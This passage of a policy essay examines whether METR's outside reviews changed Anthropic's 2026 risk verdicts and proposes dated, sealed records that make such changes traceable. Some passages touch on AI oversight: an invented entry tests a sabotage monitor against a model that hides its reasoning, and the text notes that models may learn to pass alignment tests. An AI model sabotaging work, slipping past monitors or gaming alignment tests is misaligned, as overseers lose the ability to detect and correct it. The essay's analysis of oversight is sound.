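METR published its reviews of the August report in October and November, too late to have raised the misalignment rating. METR had begun working with Anthropic's internal data on 12 August, but this was only two days before the report came out, and the work was on a different subject, the speed of AI research.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report. As of August it had not, according to Zvi, who recommended that it do so next time. METR later reviewed the report, but at Anthropic's invitation, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A request from the trustees would have mattered most before the report came out, when a reviewer could still have affected the rating.

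There is a stronger case that outside testing changed the rating. The institute's report came out ten days before the Risk Report and is one of the disclosures that Anthropic's explanation could refer to. But Anthropic mentioned "disclosures" only in general and did not say how much weight it gave to each. Its own three incidents might have been enough to raise the rating without the institute's report. Anthropic also had little time to study the institute's findings, and was still analysing both sets of incidents on 31 August.

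The most defensible description is that evidence from cybersecurity tests changed the verdict, that outsiders helped produce some of that evidence, and that Anthropic alone decided what it meant. This does not count as a success for external review, because the external reviewers had not yet reviewed anything.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a harder case. A doubling in the pace of progress is enough to cross it if automation plausibly explains the doubling. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it, and that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and had not worked on the assessment or seen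 its unredacted version.

Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its research speed attributable to AI, first in August and again in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. That score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi quotes these findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential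 RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

METR had much better access than in 2025. It conducted about 15 staff interviews, up from one, and Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, computing figures, and data on staff and code. METR considered the two employees who worked most closely with it to be Anthropic's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. Anthropic withheld some information that it considered too sensitive.

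METR had several reservations about the estimate. Scripps News reported that METR was concerned the acceleration might apply only to tasks that software can grade, and not to "messy" ones. METR also gave little weight to the polls in which staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was because employees had answered with little effort, and because a person can work much faster without the whole company doing so.

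### Why both claims can be true

METR and Anthropic were answering different questions. The main figure in METR's report is the total increase in pace, whatever the cause. Anthropic's September conclusion concerned a doubling attributable to AI. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72 times the earlier rate.

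If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate for AI alone to double it, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. That total is above METR's central estimate but inside its confidence interval. METR was very uncertain about the 80%, so the calculation shows only that the two claims are compatible.

Cotra reads the policy as requiring that the overall pace double and that automation be a plausible explanation for the increase, not that AI account for the whole doubling. She concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A stricter reader would subtract the acceleration that had other causes and conclude from the same numbers that Anthropic had not.

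The multiple also depends on the comparison period. METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. According to Infobae, METR itself warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose, with invented figures, that the index rose 10 points a year in METR's comparison period and 19 points a year afterwards, a multiple of 1.9. If the fastest earlier rate was 12 points a year, the multiple under the policy would be 19 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.6.

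METR also had newer data. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed training runs for three internal models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. A September card could not take full account of a model that finished training in October. The estimates rose as newer models came in:

| Source | Estimated pace, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
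| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card, 22 September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, 5 November, on Anthropic's index | 1.9 |

According to Infobae, the figures of 1.7 and 1.9 differ because METR included unreleased models. Anthropic's published estimate was therefore already approaching METR's, which METR calculated largely from Anthropic's scores.

METR and Anthropic disagreed about the models of 15 July, which METR thought might already have crossed the threshold, so later models cannot explain the disagreement. Scripps News quotes METR as saying that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

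### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say which findings depended on that material. But METR acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

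Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed his full statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

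The argument is somewhat persuasive here, because a description of what makes AI research faster would help anyone who wants to speed it up. But accepting it leaves readers with little besides METR's judgement on the most important points, including whether anything is likely to slow the acceleration.

McCandlish's agreement does not show that METR changed his mind. He published it after reading the report, and Anthropic's staff had been studying the same data. METR may well have changed its view more than Anthropic did. Zvi was surprised that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and METR said its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

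McCandlish also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress, including where it stood under its policy. No such analysis had turned up by the end of November 2026. Anthropic did state where it stood under the policy, in a document written for investors.

### The threshold verdict in the prospectus

In the week of METR's report, Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It filed another amendment on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it had now determined it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

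The day before, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for both because an expected doubling is enough.

Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling. METR reported on 5 November that the pace had roughly doubled, and Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later. METR's finding came early enough to have influenced that conclusion. Anthropic had to read METR's full report before redacting it, so it knew the findings before the public did, and possibly before it wrote that it might soon meet the threshold.

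But METR's questions could already have influenced the September verdict. METR had been working with Anthropic for 41 days when the Opus 5.5 card came out, and it published its own pre-release evaluation of that model the same day. The August report is a better baseline because METR had only just begun its work, though it leaves nearly three months in which other things could have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

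Several of them did happen. Anthropic finished training more capable models, its own estimates rose, and, as a prospective issuer, it became legally required to warn investors about important risks. Any of these might have led it to declare the threshold met even without METR. METR may have hastened the declaration, or made it awkward for Anthropic to keep saying it had not yet met the threshold. In the statement Zinner quotes, Anthropic gave its reasons but did not mention METR. The sequence of events makes some influence plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than METR's account of the chain-of-thought finding, in which a specific question led to a specific discovery.

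Anthropic announced changes in practice soon afterwards. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reproduces his post, also describes a new rule barring newly trained models that advance the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety.

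These measures fit METR's warning that AI research could accelerate further, but they also fit Anthropic's existing plans. According to 80,000 Hours, the company had intended to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all its internal AI development by the time it reached the threshold. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay. That leaves METR's report, his own earlier call to slow the industry down, and the threshold itself as possible explanations.

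## Records that would let an outsider trace a change

Anthropic probably knows why it changed its practices in November 2026, but outsiders can only guess, because they do not know what the company had planned before it read METR's findings. Developers already have dated drafts, reviewers' comments and messages about revisions, so they could make changes traceable mostly by keeping these records in order and releasing them in some form.

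### The smallest useful record

Six items would let a reader test the main rival explanations for a change.

| Item | What it contains | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Dated conclusion | The verdict and its main premises, in exact words, before the reviewer comments | The developer held its final view all along |
| Versions | The date and number of the text the reviewer read, and of the text that followed | The two conclusions concern different models, thresholds or drafts |
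| Numbered recommendations | Every recommendation, with its disposition and the reason | The developer lists only the advice it took, or credits the reviewer with a change nobody requested |
| Reviewer's check | The reviewer's own statement of whether the developer did what it reports | The developer overstates its response |
| Other causes | Earlier plans, internal objections, incidents and other reviewers' advice behind each revision | The change would have happened anyway |
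| Publication terms | What the developer could block and what it removed | The reviewer objected but could not tell the public |

METR's paired reviews provide much of the second and fourth items for one of Anthropic's reports, and OpenAI's gpt-oss list provides part of the third. Developers have rarely provided the fifth item, which is also the hardest to verify because the evidence is inside the company.

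The first item is useful only if the conclusion is precise. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. If a developer writes only that a risk is "low", it could revise its private estimate from 3% to 0.5% without changing the published wording. A developer that can't defend a number could still list the premises its conclusion depends on and say what evidence would make it abandon each one.

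The right to publish must also cover the developer's responses. METR (2026) instructs its staff to use only public information to support any comments on AI companies. Under a rule like this, a reviewer who learned in confidence that their objection had reversed the developer's conclusion could not mention it in an interview. The developer would have to disclose the reversal or let the reviewer include it in an official report.

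### An invented entry

The following entry shows how a developer might record its response to one recommendation. The company, model, dates and results are all invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion on 2 March | Sabotage risk is "very low", partly because monitoring would catch at least 90% of attempts |
| Version reviewed | Draft 1.2, sent to the reviewer on 3 March |
| Recommendation 4, received 6 March | Test the monitor when the model does not write out its reasoning |
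| Disposition | Partly adopted. The company ran 200 short trials but no long ones, for lack of time |
| Result | The monitor caught 148 of 200 attempts (74%) |
| Revision | Draft 1.4, 27 March: the 90% claim now applies only to visible reasoning, and the verdict is "low" |
| Other causes | An employee raised the same gap on 10 March. The company had planned no such test before 6 March, and no relevant incident occurred |
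| Reviewer's check, 2 April | The reviewer confirms the test and the revision, and disagrees with omitting long trials |
| Publication terms | The company could redact security details only. It made one redaction, which did not affect this entry |

This entry is good evidence that the review changed the facts, the argument and the verdict. It doesn't completely settle what would have happened without the review, because the employee might have persuaded the company to run the same test a few weeks later. But a reader can see that the reviewer asked first and can judge whether the employee's objection would probably have been enough.

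The entry also records a gap in the company's response, which included no long trials. Without the reviewer's check, a company might write "adopted" and let readers assume it had done everything the reviewer wanted.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, covers external review. Anthropic says it will work toward regular public reviews of its risk reports, but it must complete one only if a report meets two conditions. The first is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The second is that the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that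 a report meets the second condition.

It is unclear whether the first condition now holds. Anthropic has declared the threshold met based on its overall progress, but not by its model Mythos 5.2. The review rule refers to models, so Anthropic could argue that no model has triggered it, although the threshold itself covers an acceleration in the company's research. The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, will probably show how the company interprets the rule.

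The Trust can also request a review of all or part of any report. Anthropic gave it this power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the choice of reviewers. But these reviews may be private, so the public might not learn about them.

Anthropic selects reviewers who know how tests of dangerous capabilities can give misleading results. Its conflict-of-interest rules also cover the reviewers' managers. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers, but at least one must see each section. The company may withhold text from reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the text is sensitive.

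Timing makes it harder for these reviews to change a verdict. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before Anthropic submits it to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of that submission. A formal review therefore tends to begin after the company has settled its verdict. Readers can still compare any later revision with the approved report, although that report would already reflect any changes prompted by outside comments on earlier drafts.

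Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report. Reviewers would then have a better chance of changing the report, but their influence would be harder to see unless Anthropic also preserved the draft they had read.

Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers assess the report's redactions, whether it contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is. They also say which key claims they disagree with and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They must protect confidential information, but the policy otherwise lets them publish freely, including about Anthropic's conduct during the review. SecureBio has less freedom in its current review because organisations in Anthropic's lowest access tier need approval to publish.

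The policy does not require Anthropic to respond to recommendations, publish the draft that preceded a review or explain what caused a revision. Each risk report must describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last one, so readers could learn, for example, that Anthropic had expanded its monitoring, but not that a reviewer had prompted it. Readers would know that a public review took place and what the reviewer thought. They would see a change in the verdict only if Anthropic published a revision, and would learn the cause only if Anthropic or the reviewer chose to explain it.

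*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the policy's risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review could confirm that Anthropic sent a report to an outsider on time, but it does not cover whether the company's conclusions were right.

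Anthropic keeps a better record of changes to the policy than it requires for changes to its risk conclusions. In April 2026, it explained that readers had found two passages unclear. One, about compressing two years of AI progress into one, could have meant doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it had meant overall progress, rewrote the passage and published a redline, a copy of the policy with every change marked. It did not name the readers, but anyone can see the old text, the new text and the reason for the change. Anthropic could publish the same kind of record for changes to the unredacted parts of a risk report.

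### Other companies' frameworks and the law

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no comparable section. If the Safety Advisory Group consults outside experts, OpenAI does not have to publish their advice or its response, so an outsider might learn that a review took place but not what it changed. The gpt-oss list disclosed more than the framework required.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) relies mainly on internal approval. When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, a governance body must find the argument for its safety adequate before general release. The framework does not require Google to publish outsiders' recommendations, the company's responses or the version they reviewed. Readers may learn about outside testing from a model's published report, but the framework gives them no way to trace the effect of that testing.

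California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also state how much outside evaluators were involved. That statement would show that a review took place, but a developer could comply without saying whether the evaluators disagreed with it.

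SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety or security. They must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This could help an investigator later recover a withheld passage. The retention rule covers only information redacted from published documents, so it doesn't require developers to keep every draft.

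The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to the minimum record. The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for general-purpose AI. The model report includes any available reports by independent evaluators, or an explanation of why no such evaluator took part. When signatories update a model report, they add a changelog with a version number and date, stating how and why the report changed.

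The AI Office could use these filings to trace some changes made after the first filing. Earlier changes might leave no trace, because a signatory need not file the draft it wrote before an outside review. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive material. Under the Code, most readers would therefore learn only that a review took place, while the AI Office might also see a change and the company's explanation for it.

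Lawmakers could add the missing items to future rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the pace of AI development. A requirement that developers answer each recommendation would fit easily into such a law, and the government would not have to decide whether the reviewer or the developer was right.

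### How other fields keep track

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, numbers its recommendations and publicly lists each one as open, closed as implemented or closed as not implemented, usually with a note on what the agency has done. The agency's comments on the draft report normally appear with the final version, so readers can see whether it initially agreed. GAO staff check the agency's evidence before closing a recommendation as implemented, much as an external reviewer could check an AI developer's changes.

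GAO also measures how many of its recommendations agencies have implemented after four years. AI developers replace their models much faster than that, but counting their responses only at launch can still miss recommendations they adopt later. A developer could list unfinished recommendations in each risk report until the reviewer agreed to close them.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is closer to an AI reviewer's position because it can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. But the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days and say whether it will carry out a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and why.

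The Board then classifies the response. Its categories include acceptable action, unacceptable action, and "acceptable alternate action", which means the recipient solved the problem another way. The Board closes a recommendation as "reconsidered" if the recipient rejects it for reasons the Board accepts, such as already doing what the Board asked. These categories would be valuable in AI reviews because they separate the review's influence from what the developer had already done, and let a reviewer record a change of mind without treating it as a defeat.

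Neither body's system proves what would have happened without its advice, because an agency may implement a recommendation in response to a new law or a scandal. But a numbered recommendation, a dated response and an independent check leave far fewer possible explanations for a decision than a general statement that outside feedback informed it.

Some scientific journals provide another model by publishing a peer-review file with each paper, containing the reviewers' reports and the authors' point-by-point replies. *Nature* has done this automatically for newly submitted research papers since June 2025, and reviewers can remain anonymous. A reader can match an objection to the authors' answer and, if an earlier version is public, to the text that changed.

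Preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal publishes them, allow that comparison on a larger scale. Brierley and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared the preprint and journal versions of life science papers that had appeared in both forms in the early months of 2020. They used software and human annotators, who judged whether the conclusions in the abstracts had changed.

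The conclusions changed in 17.2% of the abstracts about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes did not qualitatively alter the paper's conclusions. The number of tables and figure panels changed little. Peer review may therefore leave most conclusions unchanged even when authors have to answer detailed criticism, which is another reason not to treat an unchanged AI risk conclusion as proof that a review failed.

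The percentages don't measure how often reviewers changed conclusions, because authors may have revised in response to new data, an editor's request or readers' criticism of the preprint. Some may also have posted the preprint after a first round of reviews, which would hide the reviewers' earlier influence. The sample left out papers that journals rejected or took longer to publish, and those might have changed more. To find out why a conclusion changed, a reader needs the reviews and replies as well as the public versions.

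### Objections to publishing drafts

The strongest objection to releasing drafts is that they could reveal commercial secrets, which, as Reuters reported, can overlap with the evidence about risk. A draft might describe how much computing power a company used or which training method improved its models. A rival could learn from both the drafts and the changes between them.

Anthropic deals with this by giving evaluators deep access and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions instead of the underlying material. This protects more secrets than publishing drafts would, but readers have to trust the evaluator. Cotra objects to relying on opaque judgement because the science of how humans might lose control of AI is so young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and developers may have trained their models to do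 well on the existing alignment tests. An expert's verdict is therefore less useful if other experts can't examine the evidence.

Showing how a review influenced a developer takes much less technical detail than showing the evidence for its verdict. Anthropic could state what it had concluded about its research threshold the day before it received METR's report without revealing how it trains its models. It could also say that a recommendation about monitoring changed its safeguards but not its verdict, without explaining how the monitor works. Trade secrets may justify withholding a paragraph, but rarely the date of a recommendation or how the developer responded to it.

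Misuse is a more serious concern for some entries. If a reviewer discovers that a filter misses certain requests about biological weapons, publishing the objection before the company repairs the filter could help an attacker. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix it before they publish. An AI developer could likewise delay an entry until it had fixed the weakness, while disclosing immediately that it was withholding one. Some information about weapons would remain dangerous after the repair, so the developer would have to withhold those details permanently.

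Publication might also make drafts less candid. Staff may avoid writing down a worrying estimate if they expect to see it in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and a company preparing to sell shares has even more reason to be careful. US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold internal deliberations for a similar reason, though this protection ends after 25 years.

Developers could reduce the problem by preserving only the draft they send to the reviewer, rather than every working draft. Its writers already know that an outsider will read it. Developers might still polish it beforehand, but in most cases outsiders currently have no draft to compare.

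Reviewers may also behave differently when their reviews are public. A reviewer who expects readers to count adopted recommendations could pad the list with easy ones, and one who wants attention could exaggerate a minor disagreement. Evidence from journals is mixed but fairly reassuring. Van Rooyen and colleagues (2010) found in a randomized trial at the *BMJ* that telling reviewers their signed reports might appear online had no important effect on quality, although many declined to take part and those who agreed spent longer on their reports. Bravo and colleagues (2019) studied five journals that had begun publishing reviews and found no significant drop in scholars' willingness to review.

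Journal reviewers usually have less at stake than an organisation that wants a developer to invite it back, so these results may not fully apply to reviews of AI developers. Grading each objection by its importance, as METR does, would at least make padding easier to spot.

### Sealed and delayed drafts

Developers could protect sensitive drafts and still prove later what they had written. One method uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long document from the hash alone. The procedure would have four steps:

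1. The developer adds a long random code to the draft, calculates the hash and publishes it with the date.
2. The reviewer calculates the hash of the copy it received and confirms that the two match.
3. After an agreed delay, such as a year, the developer releases the draft and the random code, or shows them to a regulator.
4. Anyone who has the file calculates the hash again and checks that the draft is the original one.

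Without the random code, an outsider could work out a short entry such as "very low" by hashing a few likely verdicts and seeing which one matched. A redacted draft would fail the final check, because removing a sentence changes the hash. To avoid this, the developer could seal the verdict, the premises and each section separately, each with its own code, and release only the parts that are safe to publish.

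A matching hash shows that nobody altered the draft after the stated date, but not that the draft contained the company's honest view. Somebody with access to other internal records would have to check whether it did. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust already receive the risk report together with the internal feedback on it, so they could compare the sealed draft with what employees told management at the time.
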